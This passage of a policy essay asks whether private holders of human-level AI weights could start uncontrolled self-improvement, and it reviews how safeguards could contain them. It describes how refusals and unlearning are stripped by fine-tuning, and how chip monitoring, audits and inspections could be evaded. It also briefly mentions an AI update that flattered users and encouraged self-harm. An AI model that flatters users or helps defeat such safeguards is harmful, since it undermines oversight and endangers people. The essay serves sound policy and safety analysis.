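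The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view. According to Yudkowsky's summary, which Yudkowsky says Hanson had not confirmed, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. AIs would do a growing share of the world's work, and growth would speed up gradually until the economy doubled every one to twelve months. The change would be enormous, but it would happen across the whole economy, and people would have some time to react.

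Hanson's argument applies especially to a holder in hiding. An open company can sell its AI, spend the money on chips and use the better AI to earn more. Cunningham and colleagues include this cycle among the forces that could sustain acceleration. The holder has to do this in secret, and gets most new tools and methods from other people. In the worked example, nearly all of the holder's progress comes from copying public research, which shortens the wait from 316 years to 16.

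Under a cap, a holder could start with all of that shared progress and would have to make only the final step, past human level, alone. Hanson's view could then be correct about the years before AI reaches the cap, and Yudkowsky's about what happens once someone exceeds it.

### An AI that needs hardly any compute

All these estimates are based on the assumption that advanced AI needs a lot of compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that it does not. He thinks large language models get almost all their ability from imitating human text and will never be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that learns the way the human cortex does. He argues that the brain proves such a method exists and, like the 2010 LessWrong commenter, that its description must be short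 enough to fit in the genome.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming card could both train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch and run it. A commenter's rough estimate that a brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime makes low training figures seem less implausible, since the holder's server could do as many in three years. Byrnes thinks that once the new approach showed impressive results, people would need at most 30 person-years of further research, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. If the holder's server did the work of 130 people, the middle estimate, it would complete 30 person-years of research in under three months.

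This would invalidate the 316-year figure. The growth would not depend on self-improvement, because the first good version might already be far beyond human ability or might need only a longer training run to get there.

Byrnes's critics find such a sudden jump unlikely. They argue that companies have spent enormous sums looking for better methods, and that even an incomplete version of this one should be useful enough to attract their attention and money. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they could have been found, though he cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions. But he replies that an AI that does not imitate people must learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess, and will have little to show until it is close to human level.

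Another objection is that several designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Byrnes's defenders answer that those designs may all share a limit that a very different design would escape. A third critic calculated that storing a brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 3,000 of the best gaming cards. The calculation is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's view because nobody knows how many numbers a machine would need for each connection.

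Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, much like search engines. They now carry out a growing share of AI research, which is evidence against that prediction. But a far more efficient method might still exist, and his argument from the brain does not depend on what language models can do.

The scenario does not depend on stolen or published weights. Tens of thousands of people could build such an AI once the method was known, and Byrnes thinks the method will probably come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. A private copy would add one more searcher. If the chance of finding the method first is proportional to research effort, a holder with a hundred-thousandth of a laboratory's compute has about one chance in 100,000 of finding it before the laboratory does, and 5,000 such holders together have about a 5 per cent chance.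 These figures apply only if the laboratory is also searching. A cap might forbid that, and the holders would then have fewer competitors.

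## Whether the copy itself can be locked against this use

If a developer could build an AI that no holder could use for AI research, nobody would need to find the holders. A stolen copy could still write letters, keep accounts and program, but it could not be used to start uncontrolled self-improvement. Developers could try to prevent this use by training the AI to refuse, by keeping material on AI research out of its training data, or by removing the skill after training. They could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, or keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet.

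A lock inside the weights has to hold against someone who has the file and can change any number in it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a demanding standard for removing a skill, which is that restoring it should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

### Trained refusals

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, which are separate programs that check what users send and what the model answers. A holder can switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights. But according to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), safety training changes the weights only slightly and hides dangerous knowledge without deleting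 it. A short round of further training, called fine-tuning, can bring the knowledge back, sometimes by accident.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well the refusals of 21 open-weight models withstood nine kinds of tampering. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful), and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Casper and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

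A refusal to do AI research would also be hard to define, because a seed's work would consist largely of ordinary jobs, such as making a program run faster or finding out why an experiment failed. The AI would have to infer from many harmless requests that the holder was building a successor, and the holder controls everything the AI sees.

### Training that resists tampering

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method meant to make a model more resistant to tampering. During training, the developer simulates attacks on the model's safeguards and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less.

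TAR has done badly in later tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose not to compare their method with TAR because two earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested five specially defended versions of a Llama model, including one defended with TAR, and all five lost their safeguards.

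Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. The holder's server would take about ten minutes to run 300 steps on a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time, with batches of the size O'Brien and colleagues used.

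### Leaving the material out

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no suppressed knowledge for someone to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text about biology that might help somebody make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then checked some of the flagged ones. This added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The stricter version used only keywords and discarded 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, yet the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

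Filtering may work even better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material token by token, to keep the rest of each document, and found that the effect grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Its scores on medical exams fell to about the level of guessing, but its scores in other subjects, including biology, did not noticeably drop.

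If a developer could do the same to AI research skill in a human-level AI trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the AI would be too weak a seed to worry about. It would be about as good at research as a model trained with 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is slightly less than Alibaba used for Qwen-7B in 2023.

Filtering has worked less well in other tests. When Anthropic filtered harmful material out of a medium-sized model's training data, the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Casper and colleagues mention that filtering was also ineffective in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness.

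A holder can also supply information the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when given a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack. It is still unclear how much such passages help with complex work. Human experts search the literature better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether expertise gives large models the same advantage.

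### Removing a skill afterwards

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous skill later would have to retrain the model from scratch. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the skill from the finished model with much less computation. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes one that reduced a model's score on a programming test to zero while preserving its ability to solve school mathematics problems. This is some evidence that related skills can be separated, but a score of zero does not show how much retraining would restore the skill. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of retraining steps have often been enough to reverse unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods using little computation cannot be relied on to produce the same model as training without the data, because their effect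 depends on the order in which the model learned things.

A newer approach trains the model so that specific skills can be removed later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a model and direct most of what it learns about each sensitive subject into that subject's module. The developer can then remove most of a skill by deleting its module. They did this for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. Removal worked about as well as filtering and held up better than unlearning, and one training run replaced five. But they tested it against retraining on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the skill.

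### Why AI research is harder to remove than biology

None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to do AI research. The Lisp result comes closest to showing that a developer can remove one kind of programming and leave the rest, but Lisp is a rare language whose code is easy to identify. AI researchers mostly write in Python, like many office programmers, and use the same statistics and testing habits as other scientists. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill that is closely tied to a useful one. Their example is computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

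A developer could still filter machine learning out of the training data, removing the papers, the textbooks and the code for training models. The resulting AI would resemble a good physicist who had never read about machine learning, and physicists regularly move into AI research. Its holder could also give it the missing literature. If there are 250,000 public papers on machine learning, with 15,000 tokens each, the holder's server could train the copy on all of them in under three days. Those papers would contain about twelve times as much text as the filtered biology models withstood.

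O'Brien and colleagues used biology texts from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, so they hope the cost of good training material will hold attackers back. This offers little protection when the material is AI research, because so much of that literature is free.

The standard for removing a skill is therefore weaker here than it sounds. Teaching a model research skill from nothing takes an enormous training run, but teaching it to a model that already reads, reasons and programs at human level might take very little training. A developer could fully meet the standard and still delay the holder by only a few days.

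The copy might also rediscover some of what it had lost. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) suppressed three small models' memory of 20 basic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, then set problems that needed the missing algorithm. Without hints, at least one model succeeded on 11 of the 20, mostly the simpler ones. Given step-by-step explanations, two of the models managed all 20. The suppression was incomplete, so the models may have remembered some of the 11 rather than reinvented them. But these models had only 4 to 12 billion weights, and larger ones might do better. Someone who holds the copy could also give it explanations from a textbook.

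Partial removal would still have some value. In the earlier example of a researcher with 28 copies, copies that could handle only half of the research tasks were far less useful than copies that could handle nine-tenths. Filtering might reduce the copies' abilities by that much for a while, especially if the holder was not an expert. Legal users would lose the same help, which supporters of a cap might not mind.

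### Encrypted weights and approved chips

Encryption protects the file without changing what the model can do. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to approved chips, so a thief who copies the file cannot run it on anything else. Casper and colleagues doubt that this would suit published models, because the need for special hardware would shut out many ordinary users, and they think it could help only in niche applications. Chips that also check what kind of AI they are running might take several more years to develop, according to an estimate cited by Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

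A company that keeps its weights private faces less risk, since the lock only has to work in its own data centres. But its chips must unscramble the weights to use them, and Barnett's warning that an attacker might recover weights from the physical behaviour of chips applies here too. A thief who succeeded even once could pass on an unlocked copy.

Homomorphic encryption would close this gap by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model but keep sole control over encrypting users' questions, so that nobody could use the model without going through the developer. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights in practice, but a model with a trillion weights is at least ten thousand times larger.

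The developer could instead release most of the model and keep a few layers on a server. In experiments with small models, attackers easily reconstructed a small hidden part. Nobody yet knows how much harder this becomes as the model and the hidden share grow. The arrangement is also slow, because the user's computer has to contact the server for every token.

All these schemes control who can run the model, but an approved user could still ask it to design a better AI.

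### Access only through a remote service

Because OpenAI offered GPT-4o only as a remote service, it could withdraw an April 2025 update that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Rathi and Radford note that users have also found easy ways around the filters on such services. The company can at least repair a filter once it learns of the failure. It can also spot patterns across requests, such as a customer who keeps 28 copies working on model training day and night. A patient customer could spread the work over several accounts and companies, but would pay for every token and leave records with each company.

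Remote access is therefore the most dependable of these locks. It works by ensuring that no private copy exists, so it fails if somebody steals the weights. Like every other lock, it also can't stop a rival from publishing an equally capable model without locks, which holders would choose instead.

### A guarantee that covers every successor

Even if every developer used a perfect lock, it would cover only the present generation of AIs. Patell and Guest raise this problem when they ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that its AI systems lack the necessary abilities or would refuse to use them. But AI already helps build AI, and a system that met the guarantee might help build a successor that did not.

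Their possible solution is for system *n* to help build system *n* + 1 only if system *n* + 1 will carry the same guarantee. Under a cap, the guarantee would be that the AI never helps build anything above human level, or anything that lacks the guarantee.

Each generation of AI would have to pass the rule on to the next almost without fail. If each had a 95 per cent chance of handing it down intact, the rule would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. A careful developer could test each new system and repair the rule, but a private holder who wanted a stronger AI would want the rule to fail, and could fine-tune any generation to weaken it. Patell and Guest raise the related problem that a country would have to prove both that its AI had the guarantee when it was built and that nobody had altered it since.

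They expect such a rule to be extremely hard to build, because developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation of AI. They also think success would carry its own risks. An AI that protects its rules from change is harder to correct if those rules are wrong, and a government or company could use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

The rule also has a gap, because people can use an AI's discoveries without using the AI. Patell and Guest make this point about weapons, and it applies equally to a seed. Suppose a locked AI finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers while working for a weather service. Whoever trains the next AI can use the method too, and the rule would not have prevented this, because the locked AI never worked on a successor.

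## Controlling the chips

If developers cannot lock the weights, governments can try to control the machines that run them. Anyone can copy a file for free, but an H100 costs about $30,000, needs power and cooling, and depends on a supply chain with only a few factories. Detailed plans for restraining AI therefore tend to begin with finding the chips. How much this helps against a private holder depends on whether somebody has already trained the AI.

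### Why training is easier to police than use

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, as Barnett points out, but a cluster of just a few can run it. A data centre with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide. The same chips would make 12,500 separate eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-weight model.

Until somebody trains a dangerous model, governments can watch only the large clusters. Afterwards they have to watch small clusters too, because anyone with the weights could be running the model on one. They would need to recognise forbidden work, such as AI research, or make sure the chips ran only approved models. Barnett expects this to be so much harder that he would rather stop developers from training the model.

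A human-level AI would count as dangerous by his definition. Governments that let AI reach human level and held it there would therefore lose the easier kind of control as soon as developers reached that level.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. He thinks governments could recover from people finding ways to fool chip monitoring. In his view, it would be difficult to reverse the spread of chips to unknown places or of chip factories to more countries, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress, or the creation or release of a dangerous model. Since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, he advises governments to start tracking chips now, even if they don't yet want to restrict anything.

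### A draft treaty

Barnett's plan follows a treaty that he helped to draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI progress, possibly for decades. The halt is meant to come before AI can automate AI research, so the treaty would cap AI somewhat below human level. The paper describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

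Scher and colleagues propose that governments ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would rule out training another model with as much computation as Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times the limit. They chose a low limit partly because better methods will let developers do more with the same number of operations.

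A separate rule covers models that exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so the treaty would let people keep running them and ban only further training above 10²³ FLOP. This limit would hardly inconvenience a holder. Training a copy on a billion tokens of its own checked answers, as in the earlier example, took 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the amount a developer would have to report. The holder's server would have to train constantly for a year to reach the 10²³ FLOP limit.

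To enforce the limits on training, governments would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into registered facilities that inspectors can visit. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A cluster would also have to move if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together on one task, or could exchange more than 25 gigabits a second. Two servers with eight H100s each could legally run in one building without monitoring, but adding a third would put the cluster over the limit.

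Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that small would take two years to reach the limit above which training is banned, even with fast, low-precision arithmetic. Their plan for finding the chips starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
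| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The treaty text allows only 120 days to register everything above the limit, so the two-year target for the smallest clusters implies that they would be hard to find. Satellites can spot the largest sites by their substations, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter in case one has been converted into a data centre. These methods don't help with a cluster of 16 chips, for which they would rely mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, undercover purchases and sales, and watching the black market. They expect sales records and inspections to help somewhat, but they list no useful method for single chips.

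The schedule makes sense for training, because a small cluster needs months or years to do anything forbidden. But someone who already has the weights of a human-level AI can run them on the first day.

### New chips

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, but it would be difficult for anyone to build one in secret. Under the treaty, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered facility, and governments would halt production wherever inspectors could not do so.

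This clause would do more to stop a future holder than the limit of 16 chips. If new AI chips went only to registered facilities, nobody could buy a new eight-chip server for private use, and anyone who wanted to build one would have to find old chips. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the stock in private hands would shrink. The treaty would also require owners to treat broken chips as working ones until an inspector certified their destruction, since a repair shop might otherwise fix them.

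The effect depends on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition for later, but say it may include hardware designed for other purposes that people can adapt to AI. If the definition covered powerful gaming cards, the treaty would take a consumer product off the market. Otherwise, holders could use those cards as soon as a human-level model fitted on one.

### What a small cluster could run

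The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is too high to keep a human-level AI off private hardware. At 4 bits per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up about 1,080 gigabytes, including the extra numbers needed to reverse the rounding. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so they could hold the model and leave about 200 gigabytes for its working memory. Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion weights, needs less than half of the permitted memory. On the middle estimate given earlier, two eight-chip servers running a human-level AI of that size would do the work of about 260 full-time employees, and nobody would have to report the servers to the authorities.

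The largest open-weight models would exceed the limit, though not by much. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding its weights to 3 bits would shrink it to roughly 1.1 terabytes, with a greater loss of quality. Scher and colleagues mention that governments might have to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents. That would exclude Kimi, but Mistral Large 4 would still fit.

The limit would have to be about six chips to exclude a trillion-weight model altogether, and it would have to fall further as smaller models improved. A limit meant to prevent training would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the amount of hardware that is safe to leave unmonitored falls at the same rate, and a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could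 monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They do not claim that their limit would contain a human-level AI. They say that if an AI could do catastrophic harm just by running, or could substantially automate AI development, governments would need more invasive controls than those in their treaty. In August 2025 they judged that existing AIs could not obviously automate AI development to that extent. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research, so the treaty's main assumption may not hold for much longer.

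### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Governments would control or prohibit work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training across many small sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. The prohibition would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such work. Narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop AI from improving while the amount of computing power stays the same.

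They think enforcement is feasible because so few people work at the frontier. They estimate from the contributor lists of several large models that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Officials could interview these researchers, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But many more people could contribute something. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

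A human-level AI would undermine this approach. On the same middle estimate of its output, 39 eight-chip servers could do the work of 5,000 full-time researchers, and officials could not monitor that work by interviewing researchers about their careers. Barnett concedes that limits aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research. Under a cap at human level, companies would be running millions of such AIs, and any of them could be working on better methods disguised as other work.

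A ban on publication might still slow a private holder considerably. In the worked example of runaway growth, public research cut the wait for a holder with one server from 316 years to 16. If those invented figures are roughly right, cutting off new methods would matter more than taking away a second or third server. A ban would do little against a small group with a radically more efficient idea of its own, which is the case that worries Byrnes. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

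### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can use a register to find the chips, but they also need to know what the chips are doing, and companies and armies will not want to show them everything. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to check this without exposing the models, data or code. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared chips did the work their owners say they did, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which they call layers because each could catch violations that another missed.

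| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Rival states may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing | Simple versions are common, secure ones need more research |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Needs development and testing |
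| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Owners might design false records to pass the test | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully | Needs little preparation |
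| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

The sensors allow a kind of audit. Suppose meters show a data centre drawing enough power for a million chip-hours of work in a week, but the owner declares jobs totalling 900,000. Inspectors would ask the owner to explain the missing 100,000. They would also repeat parts of the declared jobs on a computer both sides trust, to confirm that the jobs produced the claimed results.

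This could be accurate enough to detect a secret training run, but it might not be accurate enough to detect a seed. A 1 per cent error in measuring a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 125 eight-chip servers. If an employee could slip the seed into a large legal facility, it would not need to be on private hardware.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually be confident of catching violations, but that owners can probably get round the technical layers until research has progressed substantially. They consider only operations that use thousands of chips for months, so that small users keep their privacy. Their three human layers also work best against large organisations, because a secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers who might talk, while someone with one server may have no accomplices.

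Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would combine most of these methods. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum abroad. If evidence pointed to a hidden site, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Twenty might be enough to expose a government's secret project, but it is far too few to search for private servers. Each country's own police would have to do that.

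Scher and colleagues also suggest linking chips with slow cables. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so the cables would allow people to use AI but not to train it. The cables would not stop a seed from doing research, because that only requires running the seed.

### Controls built into the chip

Instead of sending inspectors to the chips, governments could require manufacturers to build the limits in. Anthony Aguirre sets out such a plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He compares it to the security features of a mobile phone, which can refuse unapproved software and become useless to a thief. An AI chip with similar features could do several things:

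- report its location, and shut down in the wrong place;
- connect only to chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster;
- stop after a set amount of work unless a regulator renews its licence;
- run a model no faster than a set speed;
- produce proof of the code, data and computing that went into a model.

Aguirre would begin by capping the total computation that goes into any AI's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which an AI runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first cap is a thousand times higher than the level at which the treaty bans training. Reaching the second would take about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, but an eight-chip server has less than 1 per cent of that speed.

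Caps this high would require cooperation from only a handful of large companies, so he can argue that enforcing them would not need intrusive surveillance. But they would not restrict a private holder. He intends them to prevent superintelligence, and accepts that a cap on computing is unlikely to prevent powerful human-level AI unless it is quite low. For human-level AI he relies on licences and on making developers strictly liable for harm, which work well against companies but not against a thief. He also expects the caps to cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, possibly down to individual chips.

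The renewable licence is the part of his plan that could most affect small holders. A stolen or smuggled chip would stop working once the regulator refused to renew its licence. But a holder who bought chips legally would receive the same licence as everyone else, unless the regulator could tell what the chips were running.

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls. Scher and colleagues are less confident, noting that current chips lack firmware (the software built into a device) for tracking and that owners could refuse to install it. They cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that controls able to withstand capable governments would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be possible within months. The weaker ones may be enough against private holders, since Scher and colleagues expect firmware tracking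 to be particularly effective against people without a government behind them. However, a holder with a human-level AI could have it attack the firmware with the skill of an engineer, working on a single chip for as long as necessary.

Location checking is the simplest of these features. In the "ping" version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several computers can narrow down the area. This can reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, but not whether a chip in an Ohio office is being used to design a better AI.

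### Smuggled chips and gaming cards

Any chip register will start out incomplete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. The tenfold range also shows how uncertain estimates are for chips that have left the legal market.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Four months earlier they charged three Chinese nationals with sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* mentions reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At the prices given earlier, $100 million would buy about 330 eight-chip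 servers.

These networks mostly supply large customers, so the figures don't show how many chips have reached private holders. But export rules have failed to stop shipments far larger than a private holder would need.

Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Barnett warns that this can mislead, because the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, which can grow even while their share of the total falls. METR estimates that gaming cards make up about a tenth of the world's computing power for inference, which suggests that the number of chips outside data centres is already large. Under the treaty's memory limit, one person could keep 40 RTX 5090 cards, with 32 gigabytes each, without registering them.

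Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in large data centres, where inspectors could find them. Legitimate users would lose little, and the proposal is one of the few that would make it harder for a private group to get an eight-chip server.

### Training across many small sites

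The owners of several small clusters could also combine them. In distributed training, each site usually trains its own copy of a model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so ordinary internet connections are enough. The treaty would forbid this, but inspectors might not notice it.

According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 25 clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a month if they lost no time to communication. About 140 such clusters, with chips costing roughly $70 million, could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5. Communication would certainly take some time in practice, but Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods.

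The memory limit offers some protection. At 16 bytes per weight, a cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of at most 80 billion weights, unless its owners split the model between sites and accept much heavier traffic. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the permitted size of a cluster, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. He thinks distributed training is hard to reverse once the methods are public.

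The memory limit matters less for a holder who already has a human-level AI. Training a small set of extra weights takes far less memory than training all of them, so a legal cluster could further train a model with a trillion weights. Several holders could then pool their results.

### Chip-tracking law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the United States was close to passing a law on tracking AI chips. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. But the White House often asks for changes at this stage, and Nvidia led a successful campaign to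 remove a different chip bill from the previous year's defence bill.

The act requires less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Exported chips would need a "security mechanism" that can reveal whether somebody has diverted them, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shutdown. The Commerce Department could accept on-site audits instead. It would have a year to impose the requirement, so if the act became law in December 2026, some exports might lack this protection until December 2027.

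Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act calls for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors would insist on surprise visits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can arrange for the chips to be there. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the point.

The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

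Two other bills could help find or contain the chips. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but still needs House approval, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information. The MATCH Act, also due to go into the defence bill, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. As introduced, it would give American allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States extended its own controls to their products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). That would help keep chipmaking in a few countries, as Barnett recommends.

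The Chip Security Act could have a wide effect outside the United States because American companies design most AI chips. But the committee's version covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. A buyer in Texas could still install an eight-chip server in a rented office and run any open-weight model on it, and the act would not require anyone to track the machine.

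## How much surveillance full prevention would need

To find every unregistered server like the one in Texas, a government would have to look inside private offices and homes. Some critics think any serious attempt to restrain AI would lead to this kind of surveillance. The blog post *AI doomers will doom us* argues that restraining AI would take an "all-seeing police state", because people could train a dangerous AI on ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so officials would have to inspect all computing and ban encryption.

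With present methods, ordinary processors are a poor substitute for AI chips. A desktop processor does roughly a thousandth as much arithmetic as an H100, so matching the holder's eight-chip server would take about 8,000 desktop computers. But the critics would have a stronger case if human-level AI ran on any home computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described what policing such a world might involve.

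### The vulnerable world hypothesis

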